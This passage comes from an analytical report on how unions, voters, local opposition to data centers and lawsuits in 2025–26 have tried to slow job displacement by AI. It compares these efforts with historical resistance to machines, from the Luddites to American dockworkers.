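The writers gained less. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says that the contract keeps all the AI protections of 2023 and requires a company to notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the company does not have to pay. The actors won a similar clause, which covers only paid licenses to outside companies for AI systems that the public can buy or use. It apparently would not cover a custom model like the one Runway agreed to build for Lionsgate, although such a model could displace more film workers than a public chatbot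 would.

Other parts of the writers' contract may save more jobs than its AI clause. From 2027, more streaming and pay-television series will have to employ two writers during filming in addition to the showrunner, the writer who runs the series. This adds to the minimum staffing writers won in 2023.

The directors settled last. Their contract renews a promise that people will continue to do directors' work and, according to the Directors Guild of America's *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026), gives directors control over AI-generated footage. This protects directors' authority better than it protects jobs, because a director who is happy to generate a battle scene can do without the assistant directors and crew who would have filmed it. The contract also creates an employer-funded program to improve members' AI skills, according to the Miami Herald's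 *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*. The program may keep members employable, but it is likely to speed up AI adoption.

Television voice actors received the live-action improvements a few months later. They had won their first AI terms only in 2024 (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). In October 2026, about 94.5% of those voting approved the new contracts (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The artists who draw the characters bargain separately and did not get these terms.

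### Four years without a strike

None of the three unions struck in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* calls the actors' negotiations "drama-free" and says a walkout never seemed likely. One reason may be that studios had seen in 2023 how damaging a strike could be and made acceptable offers early, in which case the earlier strikes were still producing results. Another may be that members with little work could not easily afford to strike.

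The shortfall in the writers' health fund suggests that the slump did weaken them. The fund was short of money because medical costs had soared and fewer writers had jobs, so more were relying on coverage they had earned in better years. The guild obtained at least $321 million in extra contributions, including $280 million of new money from the companies. In RedShark News's view, the writers gave up stronger AI terms to get it. Neither side has published its bargaining positions in enough detail to confirm that, but the guild called the health fund a key focus of the talks.

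SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the studios proposed the contract's fourth year for stability, and that the union agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile for members. Actors' minimum pay will rise 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year after the 2023 strike. The contract passed with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for it.

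A longer contract serves a union better when the technology changes slowly. If studios find a use of AI in 2027 that the contract does not cover, the actors cannot strike over it until 2030, when it may be standard practice. The agreements provide for meetings and notice in the meantime, but a union that cannot strike has little leverage in those meetings. The writers' contract expires on May 1, 2030, and the actors' and directors' contracts expire on June 30, so the unions could pressure the studios together, as two of them did in 2023.

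On paper, protection grew for actors, grew slightly for directors and stayed the same for writers, but all three unions became less able to respond to something new. The actors strengthened the balancing feedback, but they will have to wait longer before they can strengthen it again.

### How to find the jobs saved

The 2023 terms probably saved some work for background actors. For other actors and for writers, there is too little evidence for even a rough estimate. The hiring minimums apply to each production, so the number of jobs they protect falls roughly in proportion to the number of productions.

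Total employment cannot settle the question, because it mostly depends on how much Hollywood films and where. A better measure would be paid work per production, such as actor days per film or writer weeks per episode, for productions with similar budgets. Much of the raw data exists, because studios report covered workers' earnings to the unions' health and pension funds and have to estimate how many days an actor would have worked when they pay for a digital replica.

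With such data, researchers could compare workers covered by the contracts with less protected ones. Suppose that between 2022 and 2026 paid actor days per film fell by 10% and visual effects hours per film by 25%. If AI would have hit both groups equally without the contracts, the terms prevented a further fall of 15 percentage points in actors' work. That assumption is doubtful, since AI may be better at effects than at acting. The contracts may also have pushed studios to use AI on effects instead, in which case some of the 15 points would be losses shifted from actors to effects workers.

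Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing the same occupation under different contracts. They could compare union and nonunion films with similar budgets, or one studio's productions in California with its productions in countries where actors have weaker AI protections. They would also need to know which productions used AI and for what, which studios rarely publish. The unions could collect some of this information through the meetings and notices their contracts already provide for, but confidentiality agreements may prevent them from sharing it.

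## The backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026

Outside Hollywood, organized opposition to AI has delayed the construction of data centers much more than it has delayed layoffs. The people who stopped these projects mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and noise, although many Americans also fear losing their jobs to AI. Data centers are also easier to stop than software, because a developer needs permits and a power connection to build one, while a business can subscribe to an AI service without local approval.

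The table sorts the reaction by what it targets, as of early December 2026.

| Target | Main motive | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Electricity bills, water, noise | Delayed or stopped construction |
| Layoffs and automated personnel decisions | Jobs and fairness | Disclosure rules; no known delay to layoffs |
| Robotaxis and AI therapists | Jobs and safety | Blocked deployment in some states |
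| AI at unionized workplaces | Jobs | Delayed deployment and saved jobs in a few cases |
| Chatbots for children | Safety | Restricted some services |
| Training on copyrighted work | Ownership and pay | Payments, but no halt to development |
| The most advanced models | Catastrophic risk | Changed only the debate |

There has also been some violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a gunman fired at the house of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center.

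### What Americans tell pollsters

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, conducted the poll.

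Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. One of the people they interviewed, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

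The poll can't show how much people would give up to protect jobs, because respondents could call every goal important, and most also called economic growth important. They also had no obvious party to vote for on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Opposition to data centers

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, tracks American data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It valued them at $156 billion for 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom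 hits growing resistance* (2026).

Many of these projects may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. If that split still held, nearly three-quarters of the disrupted investment would only be delayed.

By a stricter count from Relae, a climate company that tracks cancellations, community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the value of the 16 projects at $64 billion. Of the 16, local governments formally rejected seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

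The drop in Data Center Watch's count between the first and second quarters may not mean that opposition weakened, because some places now restrict data centers before anyone proposes a project that could be counted. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several examples. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply. New York imposed a one-year statewide moratorium on the largest data centers, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause in connecting them to the grid while the state audits projects.

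Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. They usually complain about utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One resident told local media that when a utility pays for new infrastructure, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." According to GZERO Media, Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia partly by promising to make data centers pay their fair share for electricity.

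The stated complaints of groups opposing data centers would apply equally to a data center used to stream films, so most of this opposition is not a reaction to job displacement, even if it ends up slowing displacement. People who fear for their jobs have surely joined some of these groups, but nobody has measured how many.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, doubts that AI decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. That is compatible with WilmerHale's account, which covers the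 campaigns rather than how voters chose.

Some journalists think AI had a larger effect on the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the wins at least partly to anxiety about AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

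That exit poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters can call several issues major factors and would often have chosen the same candidate without any one of them. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the results don't separate workers' fear of layoffs from homeowners' anger about power lines. Hashim's view is more plausible, given that the landslide extended to so many states. In a later article, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add that AI was probably linked to issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

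The ballot measures are much clearer, because people voted directly on data centers. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, and 40 went against the industry. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city's charter and voters in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for companies seeking tax breaks. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) calls the results a sign that anger over the AI boom cuts across political divides. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed building data centers in their own community.

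Voters who disliked data centers voted to restrict them. This addressed their complaint more directly than the response of American and European voters who reacted to robots by supporting opponents of trade and immigration. There was no comparable vote on whether a company should be able to replace its customer service staff with AI.

The new Congress does not take office until January 2027, so the election has not yet changed any federal law. Hashim expects an early bill requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models, though it would need President Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters endorsed such rules and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. As a Democrat who had already cosponsored a bill on advanced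 AI, she had a reason to read the result that way.

For workers, the most immediate effect may be on state laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the election upended Republican plans to override state regulation of AI. States can therefore keep experimenting with rules on layoffs and automated decisions, although most have not used that freedom to restrict layoffs.

### Could fewer data centers save jobs?

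Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoria, which could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity, according to Hashim. Irwin and colleagues report that technology stocks fell on fears of a slower buildout. Investors apparently thought the opposition could slow construction overall, not just relocate a few data centers.

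Slower data center construction could slow job displacement by making computing power scarcer and AI more expensive, so that employers find fewer tasks worth automating. The effect would be delayed because existing data centers keep running and a large one takes a year or more to build. A project stopped in late 2026 would not have supplied computing power until at least late 2027. More efficient models could also weaken the effect by doing more work on the same chips.

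Even a real shortage of computing power might not protect many jobs. AI companies would probably ration it by price, and an employer replacing a $60,000 salary can pay more than someone making pictures for fun. Casual uses would therefore disappear before the ones that displace workers. Stopping a data center also eliminates construction jobs immediately, while any benefit to office workers comes later.

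Relocation weakens the effect further. When Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a moratorium, which did nothing to stop the Hermantown project. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, plans to get around the backlash by converting old telephone buildings, according to a headline in The Information. Moving abroad may not avoid opposition, since campaigners have planned two days of protests in Europe, according to DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe*.

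*Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that total investment kept rising through the summer of 2026 despite the blocked projects. The opposition had therefore slowed particular projects but had not yet shrunk the industry. Statewide moratoria could change that, because a developer can leave a county more easily than it can leave both New York and Texas.

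### Laws on layoffs and automated decisions

Most proposals on AI and layoffs would make layoffs more visible but no harder to carry out. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. New York had already added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March of that year. Nearly a year later, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had cited automation as a cause. Some may have been truthful, but a company that fears bad publicity has a reason not to report it.

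Rules on automated decisions don't stop employers from replacing workers with AI. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying it was too broad. The bill would still have let a human manager dismiss a whole department because AI could do its work. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring and firing, but not from replacing workers with AI.

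A few states have kept AI out of particular jobs. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists' associations supported the law, but its sponsors mostly argued that chatbots could harm patients. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because too few legislators supported it. Taxi drivers and transit unions had opposed the proposal. Safety concerns also played a part in her decision, which delayed a technology that directly replaces drivers.

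Laws that keep AI out of a job work best when the job already needs a license. Illinois already decided who could practice as a therapist, and New York required a human driver, so opponents of AI only had to defend or extend an existing rule. Writing marketing copy and answering billing questions don't require a license, so a state would have to create a new system to keep AI out of that work.

### Union bargaining outside film

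Dockworkers have won the strongest limits on automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at East and Gulf Coast ports, got a six-year contract that bans fully automated equipment until September 2030. It also requires extra hiring when ports introduce some partly automated cranes. But the previous contract had already restricted automation, so the strike mostly preserved an existing delay. Most of the port machinery in dispute also does not depend on recent advances in AI.

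Journalists have had some success in limiting the use of AI in white-collar work. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news organization Politico had broken its union contract by introducing two AI tools without the required notice, bargaining and human oversight. One tool wrote live summaries of political events, and the other wrote reports for subscribers. The contract requires 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly affect members' jobs. Long bargaining can delay a tool further, but the contract doesn't let the union veto it.

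In Australia, a union helped reverse layoffs attributed to AI. Commonwealth Bank announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts before the national labor tribunal and said calls were actually increasing. In August the bank apologized and let the workers stay. Without the challenge, the bank might have kept the cuts and let customers wait. But the union's case depended on the bot's poor performance, and it might have lost if the bot had worked.

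Few American workers can do the same, because only about 6% of those in the private sector belong to a union. The Hollywood contracts therefore remain unusual, and most people in call centers, software companies and advertising agencies have no contract that mentions AI.

### Children's safety, copyright and catastrophic risk

Concern about children has changed what some AI companies offer. In November 2025, after lawsuits from parents, the chatbot company Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. California passed a law that year requiring safeguards for companion chatbots. These measures restricted AI faster than most labor laws have, but companion chatbots for teenagers rarely replace paid workers.

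Copyright disputes are partly about jobs, because illustrators and writers object both to the copying of their work and to competition from models trained on it. Courts mostly deal with the copying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. The settlement compensated authors and publishers for past copying but let Anthropic keep selling models that can write. Requiring companies to license all training material could raise the cost of AI, although large companies could afford the licenses more easily than small ones.

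The broadest legal challenge concerns catastrophic risk. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

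A court could in principle order a company to stop an unfair practice, so the plaintiffs are seeking a stronger remedy than most of the proposed labor laws offer. They face an early obstacle because, since 2004, private parties suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. That is hard to show when the disaster hasn't happened. The suit has not stopped any development so far. If it succeeded, it would probably slow future displacement as a side effect, but employers could still replace workers with the models they already have.

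Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from inside the industry. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of the companies building AI models have called for one so that regulation can catch up, while Trump has objected that a slowdown would help China. These executives are not displaced workers, and their reasons mostly concern losing control of AI, so counting them as part of the labor backlash would overstate its strength.

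### Has the backlash slowed adoption or layoffs?

About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, up from roughly 18% at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Gallup's figures a year earlier were 45% and 10%. Use kept growing while opposition to data centers surged. It might have grown faster without the backlash, but there is no sign of a pause like the one after the Swing riots, when farmers put away machines they had already bought.

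The number of jobs lost to AI is much less certain. In April 2026 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that over the previous year AI had replaced 25,000 American jobs a month and helped create 9,000, reducing job growth by about 16,000 a month. That is a net loss of about 190,000 jobs over the year, or just over 0.1% of American payrolls.

Other evidence also suggests that AI has had a modest effect on jobs overall but a larger one on some groups. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025. That figure could be too high, because employers may blame AI to seem innovative, or too low, because they may avoid mentioning it to escape criticism. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds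 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption to the labor market as a whole since ChatGPT's release.

Reduced hiring of young people is hard to protest now, as it was during the China shock. A graduate who never gets an interview doesn't know whether AI was the reason and has no coworkers to organize with. This may partly explain why the backlash against AI has focused on visible buildings.

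With losses this small, even a moderately effective backlash would be hard to detect. Suppose its loop strength were 0.05, so that it saved one job for every 20 lost. At Goldman's estimate of 190,000 lost jobs, it would save about 9,500 a year, far too few to notice in national employment statistics. The documented cases add up to far fewer. Some employers may also have quietly dropped plans to automate for fear of bad publicity, but nobody has counted them.

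### Slow adoption without a backlash

Three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI, and opposition is not the main reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the technology can do. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving rapidly. But a hospital that buys a scheduling program may still have to connect incompatible record systems, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

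Delays of this kind would occur even if nobody had lost a job or complained, so they are not a balancing feedback. In the formula $D = D_0/(1+g)$, they reduce $D_0$, the displacement that would happen without a reaction, and leave the loop strength $g$ unchanged. Suppose a forecast based only on AI's abilities predicts that an industry will lose 10,000 jobs a year, but the industry loses 6,000. If slow reorganization accounts for the whole difference, $D_0$ is 6,000 and the backlash has had no effect. Someone who assumed that $D_0$ was 10,000 would wrongly attribute the difference to the backlash and calculate $g$ as about 0.67.

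Organizational obstacles tend to shrink over time as companies learn from one another and buy products that work with their existing systems, whereas a backlash should grow as more people lose work, at least until they become too few or too discouraged to resist. If adoption speeds up while job losses are rising, organizational obstacles probably slowed it more than the backlash did.

Inside a workplace, resistance to displacement is sometimes hard to tell apart from ordinary organizational change. Some employees avoid a new program because they think it will replace them and others because it makes mistakes, but their manager sees only that the software is unused. Researchers could learn more by asking employees why they don't use it, and by checking whether use is lower where people have recently seen colleagues lose their jobs.

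## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Three of the nine reactions in the tables below may have delayed the use of a machine for several years: those of the Wiltshire shearmen, the hand spinners of Troyes and the farm laborers of 1830. The first table shows what each group faced and how it applied pressure.

| Case | What displaced workers | Lag | Means of pressure | Source of leverage |
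|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troyes spinners, 1789 | Spinning machines | Little or none | Riot, murder of the mayor | Weak local government |
| Wiltshire shearmen, 1802 | Gig mills, shearing frames | Little or none | Arson, machine-breaking | Rare skill; authorities struggled to identify them |
| East Midlands knitters, 1811–12 | Wide frames | Unknown, but concessions came within weeks of the first attack | Frame-breaking, petitions | Hosiers' frames stood unguarded in villages |
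| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Shearing frames | About 9 years, unless fear worked sooner | Machine-breaking, murder | Rare skill; small shops were easy to raid |
| Lancashire weavers, 1812 and 1826 | Power looms | About 1 year, then 15 | Riot, arson | Numbers |
| Farm laborers, 1830 | Threshing machines | About 20 years | Arson, machine-breaking | A fire cost more than the machine saved |
| American voters after the China shock | Imports | About 16 years until tariffs | Votes | Competitive elections |
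| Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 | AI, mostly in prospect | Under a year | Strikes | Studios could not film without them |
| Opponents of AI, 2025–26 | AI | No slowing of layoffs found yet | Permit fights, ballots, lawsuits | Data centers need local approval |

The second table covers what happened next. Confidence refers to the evidence of slowing.

| Case | Response of the state | Scope for relocation | Evidence of slowing | Other gains | Confidence |
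|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troyes | City banned the machines | To other towns | About 10 years | None known | Moderate |
| Wiltshire | Hanged one apprentice, widely thought innocent | To Gloucestershire and Yorkshire | About 13 years | None known | Low on the cause |
| East Midlands | Troops, death penalty | To hosiers who refused to sign | Months at a time | Brief pay raises | Fairly high |
| Yorkshire | Troops, hangings | To guarded mills | Perhaps a year or more in small shops | None known | Moderate |
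| Lancashire | Troops | To other mills | Months at most | None known | Moderate for 1812, fairly high for 1826 |
| Farm laborers | Troops, but some magistrates sided with them | Almost none | Several years | Brief raises; votes for electoral reform | Fairly high until about 1835 |
| China shock | Tariffs from 2018 | To other Asian suppliers | Few jobs restored, if any | Retraining for some | Fairly high |
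| Hollywood | Little direct part | Abroad and to nonunion work | Probably some background work | Pay, residuals, staffing minimums | Low |
| AI | Moratoria, disclosure rules | To other counties and states | Construction delayed, layoffs apparently not | Child-safety rules, copyright payments | Moderate |

Four things could explain the differences. Employers may have been unable to replace the workers, the machine may have been barely profitable, rivals may have been unable to use it to undercut employers who gave it up, or officials and employers may have sympathized with the workers.

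### Skill was a poor guide to success

Workers who are hard to replace can do more damage by striking. That explains much of what happened in Hollywood, where most scripted production had to stop once the actors joined the writers. It also fits the Wiltshire shearmen. But the Yorkshire croppers had the same skill as the shearmen and achieved much less. The farm laborers achieved more, even though a farmer could replace them from the parish's unemployed.

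A scarce skill protects workers only until a machine can do the same work. Employers wanted shearing frames partly because croppers were highly paid and unreliable. Hollywood's writers were in a better position because they bargained before AI could write a usable feature script.

### Machines that barely paid

An employer who fears retaliation has a reason to give up a machine when

$$p \times L > s,$$

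where $s$ is what the machine saves in a year, $L$ is what an attack would cost, and $p$ is the chance of an attack that year. Suppose a farmer saves £5 a year and could lose £100 in a fire. He should put the machine away if he thinks the chance of a fire is above 5%. A mill owner who saves £2,000 a year and could lose a £6,000 mill should hold out until the chance reaches 33%, and he can afford guards to keep it lower. These figures are invented, but they show why the same threat could work on a farm and fail at a mill.

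Most of the older cases fit this pattern. Southern farmers gave up threshing machines of doubtful value, and the rioters of Troyes faced only prototypes, whereas the owners of large Yorkshire mills fortified their buildings. Wiltshire is harder to explain this way, because clothiers in neighboring Gloucestershire were already using similar machines.

Low profits also weaken the case that the protest caused the delay, because a barely profitable machine spreads slowly even if nobody attacks it. The best evidence that the Swing riots mattered is that farmers stopped using machines they had already bought. The delay in Wiltshire was probably longer, but it is less certain because there is no such evidence there.

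Data centers are a different kind of exception, because local opposition has stopped some of them even though developers expect large profits. A county can block a project by refusing a permit, without having to frighten the developer away, so the expected profit matters less.

### Rivals who kept the machine

Competition undid several early concessions. Hosiers who refused to raise their rates undersold those who agreed, and large Yorkshire mills kept their frames after small shops had given theirs up. Farmers in 1830 were less exposed to this pressure because they could not move their fields and the riots covered so many counties that their neighbors faced the same threat. In Hollywood, the major studios all signed the same contract, although they could still film abroad.

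Wiltshire and Troyes are exceptions, because both kept machines out for roughly a decade or more while manufacturers elsewhere used them. Competition seems to have hurt them by taking their customers, since the West Country industry was declining relative to Yorkshire's throughout the period. Relocation may therefore be a better guide to how many jobs a delay saved than to how long the delay lasted.

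### Officials and employers who gave way

Sympathy for the workers is the explanation that best fits the older cases. Small masters in Wiltshire sided with the shearmen, the leaders of Troyes banned mechanical spinning, and some southern landlords and magistrates told farmers to stop using threshing machines. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, the government sent troops. The government was just as hostile to the threshing-machine breakers in 1830, but soldiers can guard a few dozen mills much more easily than thousands of barns.

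This pattern also has exceptions. Manufacturers in Lancashire's Rossendale valley passed resolutions against power looms, but the number of looms kept growing quickly. American presidents sided with workers who had lost jobs to Chinese imports, but only after most of those jobs were gone.

Sympathy for the workers is also hard to separate from fear of them. Troyes banned the machines the day after a crowd murdered its mayor, and many English landlords had tolerated threshing machines for years before the riots. In both places the workers' leverage may have produced much of the official support.

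The farm laborers are the hardest case to explain with any theory based on bargaining power. They had no union, no vote and no scarce skill, yet theirs may be the clearest delay. They could burn a rick at night at almost no cost, which gave them a different kind of leverage from being able to hold out for better pay.

### American dockworkers as a test

Dockworkers have more leverage than any other group in the tables, because a fairly small number of them can close a whole coast to container ships. The West Coast dockworkers' union (the ILWU) still agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanize in return for money and job security, which suggests that leverage alone is not enough to slow automation.

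The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed dockworkers who were already fully registered a set number of hours' pay a week if machines reduced the available work, but not if slow trade did. Employers could deduct up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that violated the agreement.

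Between 1960, the year of the agreement, and 1970, the number of registered West Coast dockworkers fell 10%, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the East and Gulf Coasts, where dockworkers resisted the changes more, it fell 35%, from 27,998 to 18,197. These figures come from a history by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, cited in Air Freight News (2023).

These figures do not show that the eastern dockworkers lost their jobs because they resisted. Growing trade with Asia brought more cargo to western ports. By 1970, West Coast productivity had risen to 2.39 times its 1960 level, so handling the same cargo would have taken only 42% as much labor. The registered workforce shrank by far less than 58%, mainly because there was much more cargo. Fairley wrote that nobody had been laid off, but he had taken part in the negotiations and so had a reason to defend them.

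The union then asked employers to mechanize faster. Its members complained that employers were making them handle heavier loads without providing machines, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered employers to supply more forklifts and winches. Dockworkers have much less reason to oppose labor-saving machines when their income is guaranteed.

The 1960 agreement protected registered dockworkers but could not keep all the work on the waterfront. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* describes how employers soon weakened the agreement by moving the packing and unpacking of containers away from the docks, to workers with weaker unions. The ILWU struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 in a dispute centered on mechanization.

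### The East Coast contract of 2025

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the East and Gulf Coast union, has used its leverage more directly against machines. Fortune reported that the union's previous contract barred even partly automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and protections for workers. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), the employers' agreement with the union after the 2024 strike, keeps the 2018 contract's terms except where it changes them.

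The ban on full automation covers equipment "devoid of human interaction," according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Employers must seek the union's agreement before introducing any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides disagree. Employers must also add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use.

The job added for each semi-automated crane does not fully replace the lost work. One worker watching video screens can handle several of these cranes, while an ordinary crane needs at least one operator. In New Jersey, the new jobs will involve maintaining equipment, not operating it. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes, which would bring 36 jobs under this rule but still use less labor than conventional cranes.

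Fortune (2025), citing an unnamed person familiar with the talks, reported that the deal gave ports more leeway to introduce new technology. If so, the union kept its ban on full automation but made partial automation easier. Employers now know the minimum staffing cost of a semi-automated crane, which makes it easier to plan for one.

The ILA also collects a payment on container cargo that it first negotiated in 1960 to make up for work lost to containers. The unions on both coasts therefore took money for mechanization, but only the eastern one now has a contract that rules out full automation.

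### Why American ports have automated less

GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones. By June 2023, four of the American ports and nine of the foreign ones had automated gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard. One American port and seven foreign ones had driverless vehicles for moving containers. Six foreign ports and no American ones had remotely operated cranes for unloading ships.

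People at the ports told GAO that labor agreements were one reason U.S. ports are less automated than foreign ones. They also said that foreign ports handle more cargo and transfer more of it from ship to ship, which is easier to automate than loading trucks and trains. One estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to justify the investment. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handled about 20 million in 2024, but that averages only about 1.7 million for each of their 12 terminals. Union resistance probably explains only part of the gap.

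The West Coast contract still allows automation, and the country's only fully automated cranes are there. But UCLA Labor Center's *New Study Examines Automation's Potential Impact on the San Pedro Bay Port* counted just three terminals with any automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The Journal of Commerce (2026) attributes the slow pace to union pressure on the public commissions that run the ports. Protests disrupted commission meetings in 2019, when one terminal needed a construction permit to automate. Port officials and others now say privately that an operator needs the union's support before it seeks approval.

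The employers' association denies that these political efforts have worked, and in October 2025 it won a veto of a California bill that would have stopped automated port equipment from using the state's power grid. But Mongelluzzo (2026) also reports that port authorities now try to secure the union's cooperation before projects go ahead. Since the 1960 agreement, the West Coast union seems to have regained some control over machines through permits, after giving it up by contract.

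How many jobs this has saved is disputed. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study commissioned by the ILWU found that automating two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or around 650. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers, cites a study that found paid hours grew more than twice as fast at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. Both findings could be right, because an automated terminal can use less labor per container and still add hours by taking cargo from neighboring terminals.

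The Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* (2025) also says that the registered West Coast workforce has grown by 50% since 2002, to nearly 16,000. It warns that Los Angeles and Long Beach have lost business by modernizing too slowly, and that their share of Asian imports has fallen from about 55% to less than 40%. Resistance to automation is unlikely to be the main reason for the loss, since much of the business went to East and Gulf Coast ports, where the union contract forbids full automation.

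Leverage did not determine whether dockworkers slowed automation. The western union used it in 1960 to get income guarantees, while the eastern union used it in 2024 to preserve a ban. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* offers one reason why unions choose differently. Parker found that in an earlier episode, unions covering many occupations cautiously accepted automation, while single-craft unions fought it. A union with many kinds of members can expect some of them to gain from a new machine.

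### The strike that helped create a machine

The self-acting mule is the best-known example of resistance that backfired. A spinning mule drew out and twisted many cotton threads at once, but needed a skilled man to control it. After Parliament legalized unions in 1824, spinners went on strike, and factory owners responded by hiring the engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that could do most of the work by itself. He patented it in 1825.

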